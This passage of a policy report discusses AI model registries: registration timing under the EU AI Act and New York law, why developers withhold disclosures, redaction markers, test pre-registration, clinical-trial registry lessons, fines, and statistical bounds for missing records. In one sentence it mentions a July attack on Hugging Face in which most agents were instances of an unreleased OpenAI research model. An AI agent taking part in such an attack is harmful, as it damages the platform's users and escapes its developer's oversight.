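
The exemption for older systems without significant modifications also supports Tarn. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that it now covers systems already in service before the postponed dates. If the exemption includes registration, Tarn may never have to register the program as it now stands. Including registration seems to me the more sensible reading, but a court could disagree.

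For systems that providers consider not high-risk, Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement and legacy system grace period* dates the duty to document that assessment to 2 December 2027. Taken literally, that date means providers would have had to register their conclusion sixteen months before they had to write down their reasons.

Whether Tarn could have filed is easier to determine, although the Commission's website is confusing on this point. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* calls itself the official database and tells providers that they must register, but the page is also labelled "POC", which presumably stands for proof of concept. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* page asks for a copy of the system's EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the Act's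 requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements do not apply until December 2027, so even if the site accepted filings, Tarn would need to declare that its system met rules not yet in force.

The answer to that question is therefore no, and under Kleene's rules one "no" is enough to conclude that Tarn has not committed a violation, whichever reading of Article 49 is right. This conclusion could change when the database opens.

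| Period | Could Tarn file? | Does the duty cover the program? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 until the database opens | No | Unclear | No |
| From the opening until 1 December 2027 | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |
| From 2 December 2027 | Yes | Probably not, unless Tarn significantly changes the program | Probably not, unless Tarn changes it and does not register |

The middle period could last up to five months if the database opens in July, or not occur if it opens in December. The Commission could remove the doubt by issuing guidance that gives the date from which it expects registrations. Until then, an official who finds an unregistered system should record "applicability unknown", note that nobody could file, and take no action against the provider.

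Legislators can prevent this by tying the deadline to the registry's opening, for instance by making the first filings due 60 days later. New York did much the same by opening its portal seven weeks before the filing duty begins, so a large developer missing from the state's list in January will at least have had somewhere to file.

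## Getting developers to report and recording what they withhold

Developers may not report to a registry just because it exists, and those that do can leave out the facts readers most want. Before choosing penalties, the registry's designer needs to know what developers leave out when reporting is voluntary, and why.

### What developers leave out

The broadest measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment of AI companies by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into building the company's leading model, such as data and compute, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. Seven companies reported on themselves, half as many as the year before, and the team searched public documents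 for the other six. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their entries, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall probably overstates how much more secretive companies became, because only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, many became stricter and fewer companies cooperated. But some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP) and energy use in 2024 but neither in 2025.

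Compute was one of the most opaque subjects. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the nine compute indicators. According to Wan and colleagues, the models thought to have used the most compute come from the developers least open about it, though this ranking relies on Epoch AI's estimates, which are roughest for developers that publish nothing. The pattern is still plausible, because a company training at the frontier has much more to hide from rivals than IBM, which puts the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. Registries with a compute threshold therefore can't rely on voluntary figures, which come mostly from developers whose models are too small to reach it.

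Disclosure can also shrink from one version to the next. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) used 24 of the Index's indicators to score 41 releases from 17 model families on their disclosure about pretraining, the long first training run on a large body of data. In 24 pairs of successive releases, the later release scored lower in 11, higher in six and the same in seven. Meta's Llama family scored 10 points, then 6, then 8.

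A total score can stay the same even when some disclosures are lost. The open models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three disclosures and lost three others, including the compute used in the final training run. Only two of the 41 releases met the standard for reporting that compute. Some others reported chip-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail about the method or the stage of training.

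The study covers only models with public weights, so it excludes OpenAI's and Anthropic's main products. A language model drafted the scores, and Islam and Zaman then checked them one after the other, not independently. A lost disclosure also does not mean that a developer took anything down, because they counted earlier information only if the later release stated that it still applied.

A registry can easily keep developers from dropping a disclosure just because they forgot to repeat it. When a developer files a new version, the form should show its previous answers, and the developer should mark each one "unchanged", "changed" or "now withheld".

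### Why silence doesn't give bad news away

According to a well-known economic argument, getting developers to report should not require a law. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that buyers can force sellers to disclose by assuming the worst about those who stay silent.

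Suppose five developers have tested their models for safety and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and buyers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent developer has 50, 30 or 10 and expect 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. Buyers now expect 20 from the remaining two, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Only the developer with 10 is left, and buyers can infer its score even if it doesn't publish.

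The argument holds only if publishing costs little, buyers can check what developers publish, and buyers know that every developer has a score. If publishing costs something, or if some developers never ran the test, disclosure stops before every developer with a score has published it.

| Invented case | Who stays silent | What buyers expect from a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| All the premises hold | 10 | 10 |
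| Publishing costs a developer as much as 15 points of score | 30 and 10 | 20 |
| Five more developers, equally good on average, never ran the test, and buyers can't tell which | 30 and 10, among the five | 41 |

In the last case, the two worst developers withhold their scores, and buyers can't tell them from the five that have nothing to report. Buyers value all seven at (30 + 10 + 5 × 50) / 7, or about 41, so the developer with a score of 30 would lose money by publishing it.

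AI companies often have commercial and legal reasons not to publish. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data and that companies may regard compute as a competitive advantage. They also point out that good capability scores help sell a model, while reports of its risks could increase the developer's liability. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time.

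Buyers often can't check developers' claims. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat their capability tests. If a developer that scored 10 can safely claim 90, buyers will discount every published score, and honest developers will gain little from publishing theirs.

For some fields, readers can't tell whether the developer has the information. A developer may never have tested whether its model helps with chemical weapons, so silence on that could mean that it doesn't know. It almost certainly knows its training compute, because it had to plan and pay for the run, but silence on compute is still hard to interpret. Grossman and Milgrom assume that everyone agrees which news is bad, whereas a high compute figure may attract customers and also bring the developer under a regulator's rules.

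People also seem to be less suspicious of silence than the argument requires. In laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants who knew a number could show it to a partner or stay silent. They tended to hide unfavourable numbers, and partners who saw no number guessed too generously.

A registry can restore some of the missing premises. Confidential filing gives developers less to lose by disclosing, and the staff's checks make claims more reliable. The simplest fix is a compulsory yes-or-no field where developers state whether they have run a given test. If the answers are truthful, buyers can separate the five untested models from the two whose developers are hiding a score, and the developer with 30 again benefits from publishing. But the field also gives developers a reason not to run the test, since they can then truthfully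 answer "no". The law therefore has to require developers to run the most important safety tests as well as report whether they ran them.

### What developers may lawfully withhold

Some secrecy is justified, and the American state laws allow for it in almost identical words. California's SB 53 (AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and section 1421 of New York's statute (New York State Senate) both let a developer redact a document it has to publish if the redaction is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

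Neither section requires an official to approve a redaction or to receive the full text at publication. The developer decides which redactions are necessary, and its decision stands unless somebody later asks to see the original. The usefulness of the description will depend on how strictly officials interpret "character and justification". A reader learns almost nothing from "We removed some text for security reasons", but "We removed two paragraphs on how staff log in to the computers that hold the weights, because an attacker could use them" shows what kind of information is missing without revealing it.

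The duty to explain also covers only documents that the law requires. Neither state makes developers publish their training compute, so they can leave it out of the report without a redaction, a justification or a retained copy. Without a redaction, readers can't tell from the report that anything was left out.

Some reasons for withholding information are stronger than others. Trade secrets lose value with age, and a two-year-old compute figure will seldom help a competitor much. Test questions about making a pathogen more dangerous may be as harmful in ten years as they are now. Cybersecurity is a good reason to withhold the details of a defence but a weak reason to withhold whether it exists. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators.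 Wan and colleagues argue that disclosing this level of detail reduces security little, if at all.

A developer can also mislead by withholding information on a legitimate ground. For example, it could redact the one worrying test result on the ground that publishing it would endanger public safety, and leave five reassuring ones. The report would then mislead even though each remaining sentence may be true. Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That ban could plausibly cover such a report, but officials would have to read the unredacted version to find out.

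The European Union withholds entries on sensitive systems by category. They go in a non-public section of its database, described in the European Commission's *Article 49*, so providers don't have to argue for secrecy case by case. This is simple to administer, but it hides harmless entries along with dangerous ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49*, a law firm's copy of the Act, also shows that these filings include only some of the usual fields, so officials see less about a police system than the public sees about a recruitment program. A better rule would hide the entry from the public but still require providers to give the regulator every field, since the regulator has more reason to examine a system that nobody else can.

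### A marker for withheld information

In place of each withheld item, the registry should show a marker with at least four fields: what is missing, why it was withheld, who outside the company has seen the full text, and when the decision will be reconsidered. Halden Labs' public entry for the invented Model A might contain these markers.

| Withheld field | Ground and explanation | Who has seen the full text | Review date |
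|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 questions in the safety test | Public safety: the questions describe ways to repair dangerous procedures | Registry inspectors, September 2026; they accepted the ground | 10 March 2029 |
| Location of the data centre | Cybersecurity: the site also holds unreleased weights | Registry staff, March 2026; they accepted the ground | 10 March 2028, or earlier if Halden leaves the site |
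| Mix of sources in the training data | Trade secret: a rival could copy the proportions | Nobody | 10 March 2027 |

Using the third column, staff who apply the rule that every record must be valid can count the test questions and the location as satisfactory, but the training data remain unknown. Without that column, the three markers would look equally well supported. The column should record both who the outsider was and what they did, because an inspector who reads a document has not necessarily agreed that it should stay secret.

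Halden should also file a hash of each withheld text, as it did for its safety log. It should give a range for withheld numbers wherever possible. If it reports "between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP", the public can see that New York's law applies, and rivals don't learn the exact figure.

What happens on the review date should depend on why the text was withheld. A trade secrecy claim can lapse unless the developer renews it with a new reason, since the harm from publication is mostly commercial and usually shrinks over time. Text that could help someone build a weapon should stay closed until an official decides otherwise, so that a missed deadline doesn't lead to its publication. The review also has to happen while the developer still has the original, which the two state laws allow it to delete after five years. A registry can avoid this limit by keeping its own encrypted copy.

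### Public, confidential and shared records

Publishing a record lets the most people check it, including New York's research centre, which has no other access. The usual alternative is to let only the regulator read it. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the statute's section on confidential reports, lets only authorised staff see the summaries of risk from internal use, and California's law restricts them to people with a specific need to know. Companies can then report problems they would never publish, but the public has to trust that officials read the reports and act on them.

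A dispute over federal reviews shows how that trust can be strained. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order allowing developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, and a group led by the National Security Agency was to write the rules. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) criticises the arrangement and reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. Meanwhile, an export control order had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks. Roughly 100 organisations had been approved for access to models under review, under unpublished criteria.

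De Mooy accepts that governments may review powerful models before release and keep some technical findings classified, but she objects to keeping the review process secret too. For decades, the US government published the encryption key lengths that triggered an export review while keeping its assessment methods secret. Following this precedent, she wants officials to publish which capabilities trigger a review of an AI model, yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and a prompt notice with reasons whenever a review leads to restrictions. Developers could then predict whether the rules apply to their next models, and Congress could see how long reviews take.

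A registry can apply the same division to its confidential section. Officials would publish a log listing each filing's type and date, whether staff have read it and whether they took any action. The log would disclose nothing about the contents, but it would show, for example, that an office had received 40 internal risk summaries and read three of them.

Confidential records can also reach more than one regulator. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. Without this exchange, other states would depend on whatever New York chose to tell them. The proposal responds to risks inside companies before release, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents were instances of an unreleased OpenAI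 research model. The idea suits New York in particular because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services.

New York's statute already lets the office send incident reports and internal risk summaries to other government bodies, and it may weigh trade secrets and security first. A shared report remains exempt from New York's public-records law, but a journalist in another state would request it under that state's law, which New York can't change. Each participating state probably needs its own exemption for reports it receives. The exchange could also be uneven, because the section of California's law on forwarding mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not internal risk summaries.

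An ordinary registry should by default publish each field unless the developer gives a ground for secrecy, and let the regulator read every field regardless. Reports about danger should also go to other regulators, because speed matters, but most of those regulators don't need to see a company's data mix. Information can leak from any office that holds a copy, so the marker should list every such office.

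### Tests that nobody reports

Developers can withhold a result without redacting anything, by not mentioning that they ran the test. This can greatly distort the record even when every published number is true. Suppose a model can solve 62% of a certain kind of dangerous problem, and its developer has set 60% as the level of concern. On a test of 200 such problems, the model has about a 26% chance of scoring below 60% by luck. If the developer runs six such tests, each with different problems, and files only the lowest score, the chance that this score is below 60% is about 83%.

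A developer needn't intend this. When a score is alarming, staff look hard for a fault in the test and usually find something to fix, but they tend to move on when it is reassuring. That is why the faulty settings file that made Model A look safe wasn't fixed until September. If it had made the model look dangerous, it would probably have been fixed within a day.

A registry can reveal withheld results by having developers register each test before running it. The developer files a short plan that names the model, the set of questions (with a hash if they are secret), the settings, the number of attempts and the score that would cause concern. The registry dates the plan and sets a deadline for the result. If the developer abandons the test, it files the reason. A reader who finds six plans and one result knows that five results are missing, which the one result could not show, however detailed.

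Halden did part of this for the safety test when it gave its 60% threshold to an outside body in advance. But it did not commit to the number of runs, and it could have rerun the test with other questions.

Pre-registration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A developer can run a test overnight, look at the score, and register the plan in the morning, whereas a drug company can hardly run a trial in secret because it needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee. Hashes that the evaluation harness generates automatically make such late registration harder, and an outside evaluator with secret questions makes it much harder.

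Developers also run thousands of small tests during training, and requiring a plan for each would overwhelm both them and the registry. The requirement should cover only tests that support a decision about release or a published claim about safety. A developer could try to avoid it by calling a test with an unwelcome result exploratory, so it should also have to list its exploratory tests of the same danger, even if it doesn't file full records of them.

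### How clinical-trial registries fared

Medicine has tried this longer than any other field. Drug companies and universities used to publish successful trials far more readily than failures, which made treatments look better than they were. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, in 2000. A 2007 law required sponsors of many trials to register them and, in most cases, to report the results within a year of finishing. Detailed rules under that law took effect in January 2017.

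Clinical trial registration rose quickly after a group of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish unregistered trials, with a deadline in September 2005 for trials already under way. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those months. The policy worked because researchers need publications for their careers, and journals could refuse a paper without going through a hearing or a court.

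Reporting results went much worse. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified every trial in the register whose results had fallen due under the new rules by September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported within the year and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all. The rate had not improved since July 2018. The odds of complying were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities, hospitals and similar sponsors. Sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few, presumably because they have staff whose job is to file.

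Later figures were better but still poor. By the early 2020s, a public tracker run by the same research group showed results, including late ones, for roughly three quarters of the trials whose results were due. In 2022 an audit by the inspector general of the US health department found that about half of 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health had reported late or never.

Enforcement was almost absent at first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues knew of none when they wrote. The agency sent its first formal notice of noncompliance, to Acceleron Pharma, only in April 2021, more than four years after the rules took effect. By then it had sent several dozen preliminary letters, and most recipients filed their results without being fined. This suggests that many sponsors had put the task off, and that it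 is worth sending letters long before imposing fines.

The comparison is imperfect because the American register covers thousands of sponsors, many of them small, whereas New York will have a short list of rich companies with legal departments. The medical evidence suggests that such companies are the most likely to comply. But the medical results also arrived in a fixed form from trials that other people had witnessed, and AI registries will have neither advantage. The tracker is easy to copy, since outsiders were able to name late sponsors without the FDA's help because ClinicalTrials.gov publishes both the due date and the filing date. An AI registry should publish the same two dates.

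### Fines and customers

Available fines differ by a factor of more than fifty. New York's AI office can impose $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, or for a false one that the developer fails to correct. Under a separate section of the law, published by the New York State Senate, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That section covers missing or inadequate reports, unreported incidents, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In Europe, the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The last column of the table uses Halden's invented revenue of $700 million.

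| Fine | Maximum | Share of Halden's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York: no current disclosure statement, or an uncorrected false one | $1,000 a day | 0.05% for a full year |
| New York: other violations | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.14%, then 0.43% |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.14% |
| European Union | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 3% |

The daily fine is small but suits its purpose. Filing a name, an address and a list of owners costs a company almost nothing, so even $1,000 a day makes refusing pointless. The fine also stops growing once the company corrects the mistake, which rewards developers for owning up early. It is less certain how the state will use its powers. Infobae reported in November that a spokesperson gave no details of how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

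Fines of this size would not persuade a developer to reveal something damaging. Suppose Halden had known that Model A's true safety score was 63% and hid it to keep a $20 million contract. A $1 million fine, even if certain, would still leave it $19 million better off. The European maximum, $21 million for Halden, would be just enough if detection were certain. If random inspections have a 14% chance of finding the error in three years, that maximum amounts to an expected fine of about $2.9 million. A regulator can raise the chance of detection with more inspections and protection for employees who report violations, and both are probably easier to obtain than a sevenfold increase in the fine. The European AI Office's power to seek a model's withdrawal from the market may deter a developer more than any of these fines.

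New York's million-dollar fines, like California's, apply only to large developers. Tarn Systems would owe a basic report on a larger successor to Model B, but the law's section on violations sets no fine for failing to provide it.

Customers can supply some of the missing pressure. McKernon and colleagues' 2024 proposal that businesses use only registered models would do for AI roughly what the journals did for clinical trials. A developer that skipped registration would lose sales immediately, without a lawsuit, and would lose more the larger its market. Business customers may already reward openness. The three highest scorers in the Index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, while companies that sell to consumers scored lower. But the three also have a much smaller presence at the frontier than OpenAI or Google, so their customers may not explain their scores.

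A ban on unregistered models only works if buyers can tell which models have to be registered. A hospital could learn little from New York's list of companies about the model it was about to buy. Buyers would do better to ask in the contract for either the model's registry identifier or a signed statement that the model doesn't have to be registered, with the reason. Public agencies could start, since they can add this clause to their contracts without a new law. If the statement were false, the buyer could sue for breach of contract, whatever the regulator did.

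## Drawing conclusions from an incomplete registry

Fines and customer demands can reduce the number of missing records, but some will stay missing. Anyone who uses a registry to estimate, for example, what share of all models pass a safety test or how fast training compute is growing has to decide how to handle the gaps. The right choice depends on why the records are missing.

### Three ways for records to go missing

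Rubin (1976) worked out in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the cause of gaps in the data. Statisticians building on his paper distinguish three cases.

Data are missing completely at random if the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the models or their developers. If a disk failure destroys every tenth safety record in a registry, the surviving records are still a fair sample, so their pass rate is a good estimate of the overall pass rate.

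Data are called "missing at random", rather misleadingly, if the gaps depend only on things the registry records. Suppose a registry holds 60 models from large developers and 40 from small ones, which often have nobody to fill in the form. Of the large developers' models, 50 have a test result and 45 of those passed. Of the small developers' models, only 10 have a result and 5 passed. The raw pass rate is 50 out of 60, or 83%, which gives the large developers too much weight. An analyst can instead weight each group's pass rate (90% and 50%) by its share of all the models, which gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. This is correct as long as, within each group, the models with results are about as good as those without.

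Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. If small developers file their good scores and withhold their bad ones, the 50% figure is too high, and reweighting by developer size will not correct it.

An analyst can't tell from the registry alone whether scores are missing because of a developer's size or because of the scores themselves. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, shows that data can never refute the assumption that outcomes are missing at random, because only the missing outcomes could contradict it. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that authors had used the phrase inconsistently. A report based on a registry should therefore spell out the assumption, for instance "small developers that didn't report have models as safe as those of small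 developers that did".

### Why gaps in AI records are rarely random

That assumption is hard to defend for AI, because developers have commercial and legal reasons to hide bad safety scores and large compute figures in particular. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), many frontier companies stopped disclosing the compute used for pretraining in 2024.

Some test scores have gone missing because they were low. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several private variants there before a release and retract scores if they wished. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. For these companies, the leaderboard showed only the scores they had chosen to keep, which biased the ranking in their favour.

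Medicine has better measurements of this bias, because a company seeking approval for a drug must report all its main trials to the FDA, and researchers can compare that list with the published articles. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones, and the published results made the drugs look about a fifth more effective than the full set of trials did. For older antidepressants, journals had accurately reported only 11% of the trials with unfavourable results.

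*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers an overlapping set of 105 antidepressant trials, 53 of which the FDA considered positive. Journals published 52 of those 53 and 25 of the other 52, but ten of those 25 articles presented a negative result as positive. A doctor counting the published trials would have found 62 positive results out of 77, or 81%, while by the FDA's judgment the share was 50%.

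Analysts can sometimes test for one form of selective reporting. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) examined 1,122 cases in which researchers proposed an AI method to replace another method. It tested whether researchers were more likely to report the AI method's computing cost when the method had performed well, and found no evidence that they were (p = 0.81). The test was possible because the dataset recorded performance even where cost was missing. It could not show whether researchers left out costs because those costs were high, which was the original worry.

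### Sixty-two systems, seven usable points

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) checked whether the public record as of 12 August 2026 could support forecasts that link AI capability to training compute. Of the 62 systems it covers, 27 are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private, and 35 are open-weight. Its main measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

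| What the public record contains | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **35** |

Only seven of the 62 systems can be plotted by capability against compute, because each point needs both a time horizon and a compute figure for the same system. Compute figures exist for 43 systems, but 36 of those have no time horizon (all 35 open-weight systems and one closed system). The remaining 19 systems, all closed, have no compute figure.

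An analyst could still fit a line to seven points. Costa warns against reading much into it, because the seven cluster in one period and nobody chose them to represent different developers or designs. Models that used more compute may also have had better algorithms, better data or more time to answer, and the line can't separate these effects from the effect of compute. The 19 closed systems without a compute figure may not fall on the same line, since their developers decided what to disclose. They include every closed system in the sample released in 2026, so the line would end before the models a forecaster most wants to predict.

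Most of the compute figures are also outside estimates, from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, rather than declarations. Epoch AI derives some of its estimates from benchmark scores, and an analyst would have to leave out any of the seven derived that way.

The capability measure also has gaps. METR replaced version 1.0 of its test with version 1.1, and Costa compared the seven systems with results on both. A twofold difference between two systems' time horizons on the old version typically became about 2.3-fold on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series could mistake a change in the test for faster progress. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. Most published scores are even harder to compare, because nearly all the results in the Evaluation Cards audit by Reuel and colleagues lacked basic settings.

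The 62 systems are an incomplete sample. Costa chose them partly because they had the records needed for the planned analysis, and lists four known systems that are missing. The sample therefore does not show that 70% of all closed models lack a compute figure, or that every open-weight model has one. Open-weight systems without a compute figure may have been less likely to enter the sample.

A registry that kept evaluation records and compute declarations in the same entry could add many more data points. The 19 closed systems need only a compute declaration from their developers, while any laboratory with enough computing power can run the test missing for the 35 open-weight systems without the developer's help. The registry could also have each new version of an important test run on a fixed set of older models, so that analysts could convert old scores to the new scale.

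### Forty models, fifteen of them silent

In an invented example, a registry covers 40 models. Developers have filed a safety test result for 25 of them, 20 of which passed, and nothing for the other 15. What share of the 40 models would pass?

Most software would leave out the 15 models with no recorded result and return a pass rate of 20 out of 25, or 80%. This is correct only if 12 of those 15 would also pass.

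Manski's method begins without any assumption about the silent models. If *r* is the share of models with a result and *p* is the pass rate among them, then:

lowest possible pass rate = *p* × *r* = 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%

highest possible pass rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *r*) = 50% + 37.5% = 87.5%

The pass rate is at its lower bound if all 15 models without a recorded result fail, and at its upper bound if they all pass. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of models without a recorded result, here 37.5 percentage points. Better calculation cannot narrow it, so the analyst needs more records or an assumption about the missing results.

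If 5 of the 40 models have failed a safety test and 15 are untested, counting the untested models as failures gives a failure rate of 50%. This assumes that all 15 would fail. A hospital can reasonably refuse to buy any of the 15 without believing that they are dangerous. But a newspaper that wrote "half of AI models fail safety tests" would be wrong, since only 5 of the 40 are known to have failed one.

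Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. An analyst could assume only that models without results do no better as a group than those with results, which is stronger than assuming nothing but weaker than assuming the two groups are alike. This is plausible if developers tend to hide bad scores, and it lowers the upper end of the range from 87.5% to 80%.

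Inspections narrow the range without any such assumption. Suppose the registry's staff test 10 of the 15 models with no reported result, and 4 pass. That brings the known passes to 24 and leaves 5 results unknown, so the pass rate is between 24 and 29 out of 40, or 60% to 72.5%.

| Treatment of the 15 silent models | Pass rate for all 40 | Silent models assumed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 80% | 12 |
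| Count them as failures | 50% | 0 |
| Worst-case bounds | 50% to 87.5% | Anything from 0 to 15 |
| Test 10, of which 4 pass, and bound the other 5 | 60% to 72.5% | 4 to 9 |

The ten inspections rule out both the 80% and the 50% figures. Only 40% of the inspected models passed, half the rate among models with filed results, which suggests that some developers didn't file results because their models had done poorly.

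These bounds hold however the staff chose the 10 models. If they chose at random, they can also estimate that 40% of all 15 unreported models, or 6, would pass, bringing the total to 26 out of 40, or 65%. If they chose models from the developers they most distrusted, 40% would probably be too low for the other 5.

Since the 1940s, survey researchers have followed up random samples of people who did not respond. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to statisticians who posted a questionnaire and then interviewed some of the non-respondents in person. It extends the method to cases where some people don't answer the follow-up either, by applying worst-case bounds only to that remaining group.

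Sampling the silent models works especially well in a large registry. With 4,000 models in the same proportions, 1,500 would be silent. Suppose staff pick 100 of these at random, and 36 pass, 54 fail and the developers of the other 10 refuse to cooperate. The pass rate among silent models would be between 36% and 46%, depending on how many of those 10 would pass, and the overall pass rate would be between about 64% and 67%. Sampling error adds another three or four points on either side. The range is still much narrower than the 50% to 87.5% without sampling, and staff sample only one model in 40.

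The method assumes that a model would get the same result in the follow-up as in an ordinary filing. That is doubtful if inspectors try harder than developers to make a model misbehave. Staff should therefore also retest some of the models that reported a pass. If they retested all 20 and two failed, the range for the smaller registry would fall to 55–67.5%.

### Filling the gaps with estimates

Another approach is to replace each blank with an estimate, which statisticians call imputation. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) did this to estimate the carbon dioxide emissions from training the popular models on Hugging Face. Of the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads, only 292 had a usable emissions figure. For the rest, the paper generally estimated the training compute, converted it into electricity using the efficiency of the chips, and converted the electricity into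 emissions using the carbon intensity of the power grid where training probably took place. It sorted the models into three tiers according to what the developer had disclosed.

| Tier | What the developer disclosed | How the team made the estimate | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emissions or energy use, or enough detail to calculate them | From the disclosed figures | 5–15% |
| 2 | Enough to work out the compute, but not the hardware or training time | By assuming typical chips and overheads | 40–70% |
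| 3 | The number of parameters at most | From the model's size, or the average for similar models | 90–150% |

Total emissions came to about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. Nearly half the repositories were in tier 3 before the team removed duplicates, but that tier contributed only about 7% of the emissions. A total can therefore be fairly reliable even when most of the individual figures are not.

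To check the method, the team hid most of the data for tier 1 models and estimated their emissions again. The typical error was 57% when it had the compute but not the hardware or training time, and 99% when it had little more than the number of parameters. Guessing zero for every model would have given an error of 100%, so an estimate of this kind gives at best the order of magnitude for a single model. The test also covers only models whose developers disclosed a good deal, so it cannot show how well the method works for developers that disclose little, if those developers train differently.

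Large errors are easy to overlook in a summary. In the test with known compute, nine out of ten estimates were within 120% of the true value, so some were more than double it. The main text of *Hugging Carbon* describes this as a difference of no more than "∼1.2×", which many readers would take to mean a 20% error.

Wang and colleagues attach a note to each record stating whether the value came from the developer, from an AI agent's inference or from a human annotator. A registry that stores estimates needs such a note, but people tend to drop it when they copy the number. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular claim that one ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. It began when John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that a conversation with a language model probably cost ten times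 as much as a keyword search. Someone else multiplied this by an energy figure for searches that Google had published in 2009. OpenAI had supplied neither number. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hours or the tenfold comparison, and only 5 urged caution or called for transparency.

The same could happen in a registry. If staff had typed the outside estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the invented Model B into the field for Tarn's own declaration, researchers who downloaded the table would have cited it as Tarn's figure, although it is more than twice the true 2.7 × 10^25. Others might then have calibrated their own estimates to it, and those estimates would have seemed to confirm it.

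Filling gaps with averages also rewards developers for not declaring their compute. If a developer that used 5 × 10^26 FLOP declares nothing and the registry fills the gap with the average for similar models, say 8 × 10^25, the model appears to be below New York's threshold. The largest underestimates would go to the developers most worth investigating.

Declarations can also be less reliable than estimates. Wang and colleagues found 338 models with a disclosed emissions figure but discarded 46 as unreliable or implausible. One small text-moderation model had declared training emissions of 0.04 grams of carbon dioxide, equivalent to running a single chip for about a second. If a registry stores estimates separately from declarations, as suggested earlier, readers can see when the two disagree. Each estimate also needs a range, a method, a date and an author.

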